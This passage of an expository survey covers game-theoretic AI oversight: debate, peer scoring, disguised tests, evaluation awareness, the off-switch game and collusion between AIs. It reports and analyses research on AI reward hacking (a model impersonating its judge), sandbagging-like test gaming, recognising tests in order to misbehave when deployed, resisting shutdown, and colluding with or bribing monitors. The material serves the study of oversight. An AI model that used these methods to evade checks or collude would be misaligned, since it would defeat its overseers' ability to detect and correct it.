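If the other AI is honest, an AI does strictly best by being honest too. An AI that saw H expects 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L, and one that saw L expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H.

But it is not the only equilibrium. Suppose the first AI always reports L and the second always reports H. Switching reports would lower the first AI's payoff from 1 to 7/9 and the second's from 1/9 to −1, so this is also an equilibrium. The overseer then always receives exactly one L, so it orders action 0 even in state 1 and is wrong half the time.

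AIs can even score higher by agreeing to lie than by telling the truth. Suppose two AIs review the same code, each sees "safe" half the time and "buggy" half the time, and their signals match in 80 per cent of cases. With Λ at 1, the formula gives each AI 0.92 when their reports match and −0.28 when they differ. Honest reviewers average 0.68. Reviewers that always say "safe" get 0.92, and neither can gain by changing its report alone. As with the two AIs rewarded for agreeing, the scores don't depend on the truth. Peer scoring therefore achieves only partial implementation.

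The rule for actions has a similar gap. Both AIs get −∞ if either takes the wrong action, so an AI that expects the other to disobey has no reason to obey. Penalising each AI only for its own action would fix this.

The overseer also needs to know what each type believes about the others. If two types want different things but have the same beliefs, peer scoring can't separate them. If one type puts the chance of an event at 50 per cent and another at 51, the squared distance between their forecasts is 0.0002. Λ must then be at least 5,000 to outweigh a temptation worth 1.

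Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which training on peer scores recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost through deceptive fine-tuning. The method needed less knowledge of the models' beliefs because a separate expert model predicted one model's answer from another's.

In a special case, making two AIs' rewards depend on each other's actions does produce a unique Nash equilibrium. Suppose both AIs see θ, each chooses an action, and the overseer knows that their biases are equal and opposite but doesn't know their size. The overseer can fine both AIs in proportion to the squared difference between their actions. If the biases are 0.3 and −0.3 and the fine is 4.5 times the squared difference, the AIs choose θ + 0.03 and θ − 0.03. A heavier fine brings them closer to θ. The theorem covers any known relationship in which one bias falls steadily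 as the other rises and both are zero at the same time. But if both AIs had a bias of 0.3, they would both choose θ + 0.3 and pay no fine.

### Debate as a sequential game

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs debate a question. The AIs take turns arguing, a human judge decides who won, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with code review. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company uses a different version of the library. The judge only has to check the version number, not understand the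 rest of the code.

The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with little computing power can settle much harder questions through debate if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Debate also avoids a weakness of peer scoring, because in a zero-sum game no joint lie can benefit both players. Each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of such a game. So if the first debater can always win with the right answer, and a wrong answer always loses to the best reply, the first debater answers correctly in every equilibrium.

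However, a winning strategy is of little use to a debater that can't compute it. Beth Barnes described this obstacle in 2020 as the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose debater A claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know the claim is false. A divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but B would have to factor the number to find it, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If A keeps subdividing and one interval in ten contains a factor each time, B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the flaw after five rounds of random guesses.

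Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 protocol that Brown-Cohen and Irving helped develop, avoids the problem by making A write out the whole argument in a form that humans can judge. This loses much of the benefit of debating only a small part of the argument.

### The prover-estimator protocol

In the 2025 protocol, B only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be right; it doesn't have to find the flaw.

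1. A, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. B, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. A gets a small initial reward with a probability equal to the one B gave to A's answer.
2. A says whether B's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the question into q smaller ones whose answers settle it.
3. B gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the smaller questions. The protocol draws one combination at random and works out the answer it implies for the larger question, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If A said "too low", it gains the implied answer minus B's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it gains the reverse. B loses whatever A gains.
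4. A picks one of the smaller questions, and the debate continues from step 2 with B's probability for that question.
5. At the end, a human judges the last small question, and A gains or loses according to how B's probability compares with the human's answer. A has to supply its evidence for this question without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt the evidence to the path the debate took.

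The stakes rise each round so that an honest A can recover its earlier losses when B finally contradicts itself or the human.

In the prime-number example, suppose exactly one of ten intervals contains a factor and A doesn't know which. B can say that each interval has a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. If A picks an interval and says that B's estimate is too low, A gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. The average gain is zero, so confusing both players no longer helps A.

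The protocol's guarantee requires that A can answer all the smaller questions and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer they imply is wrong with probability at most ρε. In the paper's example, two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If q steps of a proof all have to be right, ρ is q.

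Suppose the debate has d levels of splitting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on A's average payoff. If both conditions hold, an honest A can get at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever B does. And for every strategy of A, honest or not, some strategy of B limits A to at most

P(A answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as the designer likes, at the cost of more computing for B. The second bound doesn't require stability, so A can't profit from a wrong answer by making its argument obscure. But when a correct answer has only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject it.

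It follows that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with A as leader, A answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower gives its best response. The result is close to full implementation because it covers every equilibrium of that kind. Honesty also guarantees A a positive payoff. However, the guarantee of correctness is an average over questions, so the judge can still pick the wrong winner in a particular debate.

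The technical requirements are demanding. Each condition may fail with probability at most ε/ρ^(d+1), and both players' strategies must be within about that same amount of optimal. If ρ is 4, d is 5 and ε is 1 per cent, A is right more than 95 per cent of the time, but each condition may fail on only about one question in 400,000. The bound on B's computing also includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is 10.

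The proof shows that a suitable B exists, but it constructs B using the true answers, so training would have to find B some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating B several times for each update of A, so that A always faces a near-best response. In July 2026, they revised the paper to correct an error in the original main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

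Even when A always answers correctly, it can choose among many winning arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that A can use this freedom to pursue another aim. If an AI knew it was in training and wanted to avoid being modified, it might not try to win. The UK AI Security Institute lists how a debate would change under these conditions as an open problem.

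### A market with no fixed last speaker

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) replaces the two opponents with a series of copies of the same AI. Each copy can add information or stay silent, and the overseer rewards each contribution only after seeing all of them.

This addresses a problem with immediate rewards. In their example, a human thinks an event has a 10 per cent chance. A persuasive claim would raise this to 40 per cent on its own, but only to 20 per cent with its full context. Suppose the human values information by the expected improvement in a logarithmic score, which is ln x for a forecast x if the event happens and ln(1 − x) if it doesn't. If the expectation is calculated from the human's updated forecast, the claim is worth 0.31 on its own but only 0.04 with the context. An AI rewarded immediately would therefore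 leave the context out.

When rewards are delayed, a second copy can add the context that the first left out. Both copies are then scored against the final estimate of 20 per cent. The second copy earns 0.09 for moving the estimate from 40 to 20 per cent, and the first loses 0.05 for moving it from 10 to 40 per cent. The first copy would do better to provide both pieces of information at once, which would earn it 0.04.

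In the general version, the nth copy's reward is the value of changing the human's decision from the one based on the first n − 1 contributions to the one based on all n, minus the price of the new information. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call information inextensible if no later copy can profitably add to it, given the replies the addition would provoke. They prove that in a subgame-perfect equilibrium the first copy provides inextensible information and the others stay silent. Among the inextensible options, the first copy picks the one that immediately looks most valuable to the human.

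That may not be the best information the AI has. Suppose the human leans towards option 0, but option 1 is better by 1. The AI can argue for option 1 at little cost and can make a misleading rebuttal at the same low cost, but answering the rebuttal conclusively costs 100. The first copy won't offer the argument, because another copy would rebut it and no copy would defend it at a cost of 100. The human therefore chooses wrongly in equilibrium, even though no AI says anything false. The loss is small compared with the cost of avoiding it, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the cost of defending good information always limits the loss.

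Unlike debate, this game isn't zero-sum, so a fixed group of copies could collude to raise their total reward. The paper sets no limit on the number of copies so that a newcomer could gain by exposing the others, but it doesn't prove that this prevents collusion. Its characterisation of equilibrium also relies on backward induction, which requires the exchange to end.

### Training a model to debate

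Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate stops a model from learning to fool the AI that judges it. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. They used the answers only to measure the results, not in the debate training.

In each debate, Alice solves a problem and Bob criticises the solution. A weaker model, the judge, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learns both roles, while the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed. The comparison method trains Alice alone against the same judge.

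| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
| --- | --- |
| Alice alone, AI judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, AI judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded by the known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge and training with the known answers. Its effect after accuracy peaked may matter more. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete. With Bob, she didn't learn to do this, and her accuracy stayed close to its peak.

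Some of this stability may have come from slower learning, because for debate Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems. A second experiment gives better evidence that the arguments themselves helped. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then more robust with Bob's criticism than without it, and more robust still when Alice could reply.

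Incentives also overrode instructions. When the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, training still brought her to about the same peak accuracy as before. One version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training he rarely did, because he gains nothing by persuading the judge that Alice is right, while a quibble may win him a few votes. With the weakened judge, he often invented quotations from Alice's solution. The training therefore rewarded Alice for correct answers without rewarding Bob for honest criticism.

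In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is the default result of debate training unless the designer restricts the players. They also report a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, with easier problems, in which Alice's accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews both experiments and calls preventing such exploitation an open challenge.

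## What the overseer keeps hidden

In the designs so far, only the AIs have private information. But an overseer can also withhold information, such as whether a task is real or a test, and exactly what it wants.

### Tests the AI cannot tell from real work

In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study an overseer deciding whether to deploy an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. The overseer cannot restrict the AI's actions or punish it. The overseer can only run simulated tasks first and base the decision on the results. In every task the AI chooses a good or a bad action, but only the real task affects anyone's payoff.

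| Outcome | Overseer and aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI deployed, good action | G | −1 |
| AI deployed, bad action | −1 | R |
| AI not deployed | 0 | 0 |

If the AI can recognise tests, an aligned AI and a misaligned one will both pass them all, and the misaligned one will then act badly in the real task. The overseer therefore makes the tests look exactly like the real task and erases the AI's memory after each one. Game theorists call this forgetting imperfect recall. An operator can impose it on a program by running fresh copies or restoring an earlier state, though it would be an odd assumption about people. The AI knows the rules but not where it is in the game, so it has to choose the good action with the same probability p every time.

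Suppose R and G are both 1, and the overseer deploys the AI only if it acts well in all N tests. A misaligned AI passes with probability pᴺ, and deployment is then worth (1 − p) − p to it. It maximises

pᴺ(1 − 2p), which gives p = N/(2(N + 1)).

For other values of R, the formula is p = [N/(N + 1)] × [R/(R + 1)]. The last column below assumes that half of all AIs are misaligned.

| Tests | Chance of a good action in each | Chance that a misaligned AI passes | Overseer's average payoff |
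| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.438 |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 0.481 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 5.3% | 0.493 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 0.500 |

With more tests, the misaligned AI chooses the good action more often in each one, but it also has to do so more times in a row. It never chooses the good action more than half the time, because deployment would then have negative value for it. Enough tests therefore expose almost every misaligned AI, an effect Chen and colleagues call screening.

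If R is greater than 1/G, the overseer can do better by disciplining the misaligned AI than by rejecting it. Suppose R is 3 and G is still 1. The AI will act well up to 75 per cent of the time in return for deployment, and the overseer breaks even at 50 per cent. So the overseer runs a very large number of tests and sets the pass mark slightly below 75 per cent. A misaligned AI does just enough to pass, and deploying it gives the overseer an average of about 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

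These calculations assume the worst case, in which the misaligned AI would rather not be deployed than behave well. If it valued good behaviour after deployment at 1 and bad behaviour at 3, two tests would be enough to make it always behave well.

### What survives without commitment

As with audits, the overseer may be tempted to depart from its announced policy, but screening still works. In the first example, a bad action proves that the AI is misaligned. A misaligned AI acts well less than half the time, so the overseer does not want to deploy it.

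Disciplining is not an equilibrium, because if a misaligned AI acted well 75 per cent of the time, the overseer would want to deploy it whatever the tests showed. The AI would then have no reason to act well. In equilibrium it acts well exactly half the time, and the overseer gains nothing by deploying it. When R is 3, two tests produce this behaviour, since 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The overseer's payoff is the same as if it could identify and reject every misaligned AI.

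Chen and colleagues find that payoffs are the same in all equilibria in which the overseer always deploys an AI with a perfect record. Without that restriction, there is also an equilibrium in which both types of AI always act badly and the overseer never deploys an AI of either type. The aligned AI has no reason to change its behaviour, because nothing it does leads to deployment. Even a slight chance of being deployed by mistake would give it a reason to change. If the overseer can commit to its policy, this equilibrium disappears, because each type of AI has a single best response to the policy.

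The overseer could instead draw the number of tests at random and let the AI keep its memory. Suppose the overseer is equally likely to run any number of tests from 0 to 9, and R is 1. A misaligned AI then acts badly in the first task, because waiting only adds the risk of acting well in the real task. The overseer catches it nine times in ten, but one time in ten runs no tests and has to deploy it untested.

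This scheme works only if the overseer can commit to it. An AI that counts its tasks knows when it has reached the last possible one, which must be real, and a misaligned AI acts badly there. An overseer that would not deploy an untested AI therefore won't deploy it at that point. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier task in turn. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, and with a limited number of tests, the overseer does no better than if it had run none. In the first example, the overseer's payoff without tests is 0, compared with nearly 0.5 under imperfect recall.

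### When the AI can partly recognise a test

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined whether six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. They compared each model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one introducing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used the average difference to score other prompts. They then scored real conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, a random conversation scored as more like real use than a random benchmark question more than 70 per cent of the time.

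Choosing the best layer inflates this figure, and the two sets of prompts also differ in subject and style. Still, the models carry some information about whether they are being tested, and they rarely mention it. At most 6.1 per cent of any model's answers to the benchmark questions showed any sign of awareness, and nearly all of those signs were weak or ambiguous. The internal score barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign. An overseer therefore can't measure a model's recognition of tests just by reading what it writes.

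Heidari and colleagues also cite four studies from 2025 that found evaluation awareness in open-weight models, and reports of it in proprietary models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

Suppose the AI in the first example can partly recognise tests because it gets an independent hint in each task, either "test" or "real". A hint that is right 70 per cent of the time in both settings would separate tests from real tasks about as well as the lowest of those internal scores. The AI's best plan is now to act well after "test" and badly after "real", but when there are many tests, it also sometimes acts well after "real".

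| Tests | Misaligned AI passes, hints 70% accurate | Misaligned AI passes, hints 90% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58% | 90% |
| 3 | 34% | 73% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 12% |

Without hints, 5.3 per cent of misaligned AIs pass three tests. Screening is slower when an AI can partly recognise tests, but it still works with enough of them. Chen and colleagues prove this for hints of any accuracy, even if the hints in different tests are related, as long as every hint that can occur in the real task also keeps occurring in tests. Deployment is worthwhile for a misaligned AI only if it acts badly after some hint, and that hint will come up in a long enough series of tests.

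The result can fail if the real task sometimes contains a clue that no test reproduces. Suppose the AI recognises the real task for certain 60 per cent of the time and otherwise gets no hint. If it acts badly only when it is certain, it passes every test, however many the overseer adds. Its average payoff from this strategy is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the payoff stays positive as long as the AI recognises the real task more than 50 per cent of the time. Removing clues that appear only in real work may therefore matter more than making each test slightly more realistic.

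The overseer must also be able to simulate the task without real consequences and judge whether the AI did it well. Chen and colleagues point out that this may be hard for long and valuable projects. They add that repeatedly altering an AI's memory may be unethical if AIs have welfare.

### An AI that is unsure what the overseer wants

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the overseer's private goals in their 2017 off-switch game. An AI can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let a human decide. Only the human knows what the plan is worth. Suppose it is worth 5 with probability 0.6 and −5 otherwise. Acting alone is worth 1 on average, but deferring is worth 3, because the human blocks the plan when it is bad. If the AI were certain that the plan was worth 5, it would gain nothing by deferring, and it would act alone if asking had even the slightest downside.

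*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends this choice to a series of decisions. At each step, a trained AI proposes an action, then chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can correct or stop the action only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Unlike in the off-switch game, neither side has private information about the other's goals.

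The first theorem assumes that the interaction is a potential game, which means that there is a single function Φ of both players' policies such that whenever one player changes its own policy, its payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. The human's payoff is then Φ plus a term U that depends only on the AI's policy. The theorem also assumes that U does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing.

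If the AI gains by making this switch in one situation, its gain equals the rise in Φ. The human's payoff changes by the rise in Φ plus the change in U, and neither is negative. So extra autonomy that benefits the AI does not harm the human.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, but the theorem then adds little, because anything that helps one helps the other. If each also has a private reward between −κ and κ at each step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, this bound is 40, which is a fairly weak guarantee.

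The second theorem uses a shared reward with a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If any pair of policies is completely safe, then in the safe pair with the lowest oversight penalty, neither player can gain by switching to another policy that keeps the pair safe. This shows that a safe equilibrium exists when the players are restricted to safe policies, but not that every equilibrium of the full game is safe.

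Even a game with a single decision can have an unsafe equilibrium. Suppose the proposed action is dangerous, the penalty is 50, and asking and overseeing each lower the payoff by 0.1, as in one of Overman and Bayati's experiments. Both players receive the payoff shown.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing is an equilibrium, but so is playing and trusting. In the second, either player would lose 0.1 by changing its choice alone and would prevent nothing. A larger penalty does not remove this equilibrium but makes it easier to escape, because the human prefers to oversee whenever the AI asks more than once in 500 times (0.1/50).

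This may explain why training went well. In a grid world with lava, the two learners began by asking and overseeing about half the time, which is far from the bad equilibrium, and unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent to zero. The researchers also trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model on simulated office and household tasks, with one copy in the human's role. Over ten runs, the AI asked at an average of 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. No real person took part, and a human who had learned to trust the AI might start much closer to the bad equilibrium.

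### Private information on both sides

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), only the human knows how much she values each outcome, and only the AI knows whether its proposed action is hazardous. They again share a reward. "Contextual bandit" means that each round starts with a fresh situation that earlier actions have not affected, so only beliefs carry over.

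In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf is about to collapse, which the operator can't see. To an operator who cares about damage, grabbing the item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The other kind of operator would never want to stop the robot. The robot assigns equal probability to each kind, and asking lowers the payoff by 100. Before any warning, the operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the shelf is about to collapse.

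An operator who cares about damage therefore values the action at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If she doesn't treat a request as a warning, she lets the robot go ahead. The robot expects this, so it doesn't ask, even when it knows the shelf will collapse. But if both understand that the robot asks only about hazards, she stops the action whenever it asks. Their average payoff is then 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 higher than if the robot never asked.

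Tong's main result describes when this loss occurs. With a shared understanding, a robot that sees a hazard should ask if the chance that the operator cares about damage is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent. How common hazards are does not matter, because the operator can infer the hazard from the request. An operator who ignores that signal stops the action only if she already puts the chance of a hazard above 430/1270, or about 34 per cent. So whenever the chance that she cares is above 12 per cent and her estimate of the chance of a hazard is at most 34 per cent, the robot goes ahead without asking when it should have asked.

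Tong compares a best joint plan with a simple rule for the operator and does not list all the equilibria, but with these numbers both outcomes are equilibria. If the robot never asks, nothing contradicts the operator's belief that a request would be uninformative. The intuitive criterion removes this equilibrium, in which the robot never asks, although it failed to remove the suspicious equilibrium in code review. A robot with a safe proposal could never gain by asking, so the operator should conclude that a request means danger.

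Both sides also update their beliefs between rounds by Bayes' rule, after seeing whether the robot asked, what it did and what happened. The outcome is the operator's main evidence about the hazard. For example, an unstable shelf after a normal grab is twice as likely if the action was hazardous, so seeing one raises her estimate from 30 to 46 per cent, and she will then respond to the next request. The robot learns about her goals only by asking and seeing what she does, because her choice stays hidden if it goes ahead without asking.

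Learning from outcomes can be slow and harmful. If incidents follow 60 per cent of hazardous actions and 40 per cent of safe ones, Tong's bounds imply that the operator needs between about two and seven rounds on average to pass the 34 per cent threshold, and the hazardous action goes ahead in each. The robot can speed up her learning by asking, even though she will ignore the first request, provided she takes that request into account from the next round on. With a discount factor of 0.9, asking is better than never asking if the chance that she cares about damage is above about 13 per cent.

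### When the AI's uncertainty helps

Hiding which tasks are tests helps because a misaligned AI that knew which task was real could pass every test and then misbehave on the real one. If it can't tell them apart, behaving well in the tests means behaving well in the real task too.

The robot has no such plan, because it wants what the operator wants. Its uncertainty only makes it harder to judge whether a warning is worthwhile. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she cares about damage. Asking about a hazard then gains at most 0.1 × 840 − 100 = −16, so never asking is the only equilibrium, even if she would have stopped the action. If the robot knew that she cared, asking would gain 740, and there would be an equilibrium in which she stops every hazardous action.

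In the off-switch game, the same uncertainty helps, because the AI loses nothing by asking and the human always responds well. But Overman and Bayati cite a 2025 extension of that game by Garber and colleagues, in which even an aligned AI may resist being switched off because it knows something the human doesn't.

An overseer can keep its tests secret while stating clearly which harms it wants to prevent and how it will respond to a request. Disclosing this is safest when the AI shares the overseer's goals. A misaligned AI could use the statement to work out which actions to ask about and which to carry out without asking.

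## Deals, commitments and renegotiation outside the rules

A mechanism includes only the moves its designer thought of. In code review, the AIs may also be able to pay each other, commit to actions in advance, or persuade the overseer to drop a penalty. Any of these can bring back an outcome that the three-stage game ruled out.

### Paying for silence

Suppose the code is buggy and both AIs know it. The worker gets 2 for admitting the bug and 6 for an unchallenged lie, so it gains 4 by lying if the checker stays silent. The checker gives up 3 by staying silent. Both therefore gain if the worker gives the checker something worth between 3 and 4 in return. This need not be money, since two AIs that review each other's code can each overlook the other's bugs.

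Once the worker has lied, it would pay up to 16 to avoid a challenge. But if it expects, before lying, to pay more than 4, it does better to tell the truth. If the two AIs split the gain from a late deal equally, the price is 9.5, which is high enough to make lying worse for the worker than telling the truth.

The overseer can remove the deal by raising the checker's bonus for a justified challenge above 4. The bonus should stay below 12, or the AIs could profit by staging a lie and a challenge and sharing the proceeds. A larger bonus also makes an uncertain checker more willing to challenge. With a bonus of 5, it gains by challenging whenever it thinks the chance of a bug is above 37.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before.

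This remedy depends on the checker being able to change its mind after the worker reports. Suppose instead that the AIs can make a binding agreement beforehand. Without a deal, the worker would report honestly, so the checker would have nothing to challenge and would get 0. Any payment to the checker between 0 and 4 therefore leaves both AIs better off, however large the bonus.

If the AIs can make binding deals, the overseer has to make sure that lying doesn't raise their total pay. It could pay the checker 4 whenever the worker reports "buggy", so that the pair gets 6 for either report. This doesn't change either AI's choices in the three-stage game, but it leaves the pair indifferent between telling the truth and lying together.

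To make honesty strictly better for the pair, the overseer needs evidence the AIs can't control. If it pays the checker 3 instead of 4 and tests one in ten unchallenged reports of "safe", a penalty between 12.5 and 100 for a failed test is enough. Without the payment to the checker, the penalty would have to exceed 50, the same as for random audits with no checker.

The worker could also pay the checker not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from paying a supervisor to misreport what it found. It concludes that an employer can ignore payments for not looking when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Suppose one piece of code in five is buggy and the worker lies about all the bugs, which gains it 0.8 per piece on average. If inspecting a piece costs the checker 0.5, the bonus must exceed 6.5 for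 inspecting to be worth more to the checker than the worker would pay to prevent it. If inspection costs almost nothing, a bonus just above 4 is enough.

### When colluders have secrets from each other

Private information makes it harder for players to collude, because they have to trust one another's reports. In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) use this difficulty to design mechanisms in which collusion does not make the designer worse off.

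In their example, a buyer buys a good from one of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is private and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In an auction where the lower bidder wins and receives the higher bid, the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, the intended loser bids 1 and the buyer pays 1.

The buyer can instead pay a fixed 2/3 to the higher bidder, who must pay the lower bidder its bid for doing the work. Because the buyer's payment is fixed, the suppliers could raise their joint profit only by giving the work to the cheaper supplier more often, and the auction already selects the cheaper one. Che and Kim extend the idea to cases where colluders would prefer a different allocation. To achieve it, the colluders would have to reward one another for revealing their information, and the fixed total is too small to cover those rewards.

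The method works when the players' information is unrelated. With related information, it needs at least three players and some further conditions, so it doesn't cover a worker and a checker that read the same code. The model also assumes that the buyer's benefit depends only on the decision, but an overseer's benefit from merging code depends on whether the code contains a bug.

*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) studies two players with correlated information who share a public good. Preventing collusion generally makes the outcome less efficient, but the loss disappears as the correlation becomes almost perfect. The players' reports then differ so rarely that the designer can cancel the project whenever they do, which breaks up the collusion with little loss of efficiency. However, the paper assumes that the colluders can't prove to each other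 what they know, and AIs that can exchange their working records may be able to do so.

*Collusion, renegotiation and implementation* (Baliga and Brusco, 2000) gives a more optimistic result for economies in which people exchange goods. It finds a condition under which a sequential mechanism withstands both collusion and renegotiation, and shows that efficient risk sharing is generally still possible. But efficiency there is about the welfare of the people who might collude, whereas in code review a deal that benefits both AIs harms the overseer.

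The UK AI Security Institute lists collusion between an AI and its monitor as an open problem. It warns that AIs may coordinate in unfamiliar ways, including without communicating, which would make collusion harder to detect. It also asks what it would mean for two AIs to be independent, and cites a 2025 taxonomy of multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues, which discusses hidden messages. These are reasons to expect a problem, but they don't measure how often AI systems collude.

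### Binding oneself in advance

A worker may be able to silence the checker without paying it. If the checker can see that the worker has committed to accepting the test bet even when its code is buggy, the checker would lose 3 by challenging. It therefore stays silent, and the worker gets 6 for its lie. In the original game, the threat to accept was empty because the worker could still decline the bet, but the commitment removes that option.

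Raising the challenge bonus doesn't help, because the checker gets it only if the worker declines the bet. But the overseer runs the test whenever the worker accepts, so it can pay the checker according to the result, as in the version where the checker takes the bet. Challenging a lie is then profitable even if the worker accepts, so committing to accept no longer protects the worker.

The checker could also misuse a commitment by binding itself to challenge every report of "safe" unless the worker pays it. A worker with safe code would pay up to 4, since its other option is to call the code buggy and get 2. The checker would lose by carrying out the threat, but it wouldn't have to carry it out if the worker paid.

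Firms already make conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. Undercutting a competitor then no longer wins customers, so the promises can make the monopoly price each seller's best choice, which helps the sellers at the customers' expense.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, takes commitment further by letting players submit computer programs that read one another before choosing an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most the payoff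 from mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once.

The general result depends on how badly the other players can punish player i, which is measured by

vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Let vᵢ be the payoff player i gets when the others choose their strategies s₋ᵢ to minimise its payoff and player i makes its best response. Tennenholtz proves that any outcome that gives each player i at least vᵢ can occur in a program equilibrium. In this equilibrium, all players submit the same program text, which specifies an action for each role and a punishment for each possible deviator.

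For buggy code in the original review game, v is 2 for the worker and 0 for the checker. An unchallenged lie gives the worker 6 and the checker 0, so it can be an equilibrium without any payment. The worker's program reports "safe" if the checker's program is the agreed one, and "buggy" otherwise. The checker's program stays silent if the worker's program is the agreed one, and otherwise challenges any report of "safe". If the checker switched to a program that challenged lies, the worker's program would read it and admit the bug, so the checker would still get 0. Increasing the checker's reward for challenges therefore makes no difference.

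Honest reporting and calling safe code buggy are also program equilibria, so the overseer could again receive either report whether or not the code has a bug.

Subgame perfection excludes these bad equilibria because it lets players reconsider at every move. A player whose program is fixed can't reconsider, so threats that would otherwise be empty become credible. The UK AI Security Institute therefore suspects that subgame perfection is too narrow for AIs that can show they are committed. Subgame perfection is still the right test if an AI can rewrite its program during the game, or if the code it shows isn't the code that will run.

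The equality test is also fragile, since a program that behaves identically but differs by one character counts as a deviation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run their opponents' programs instead of comparing texts. These programs respond the same way to opponents that behave alike. For AI systems, comparing texts would work best between exact copies of the same model. Two different models would need a reliable way to predict each other's behaviour.

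*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to players with private information. In one example, two countries may go to war because one can't prove its military strength without also revealing a weak point. A conditional disclosure device would solve this by revealing the information only if the other country has committed not to exploit the weak point.

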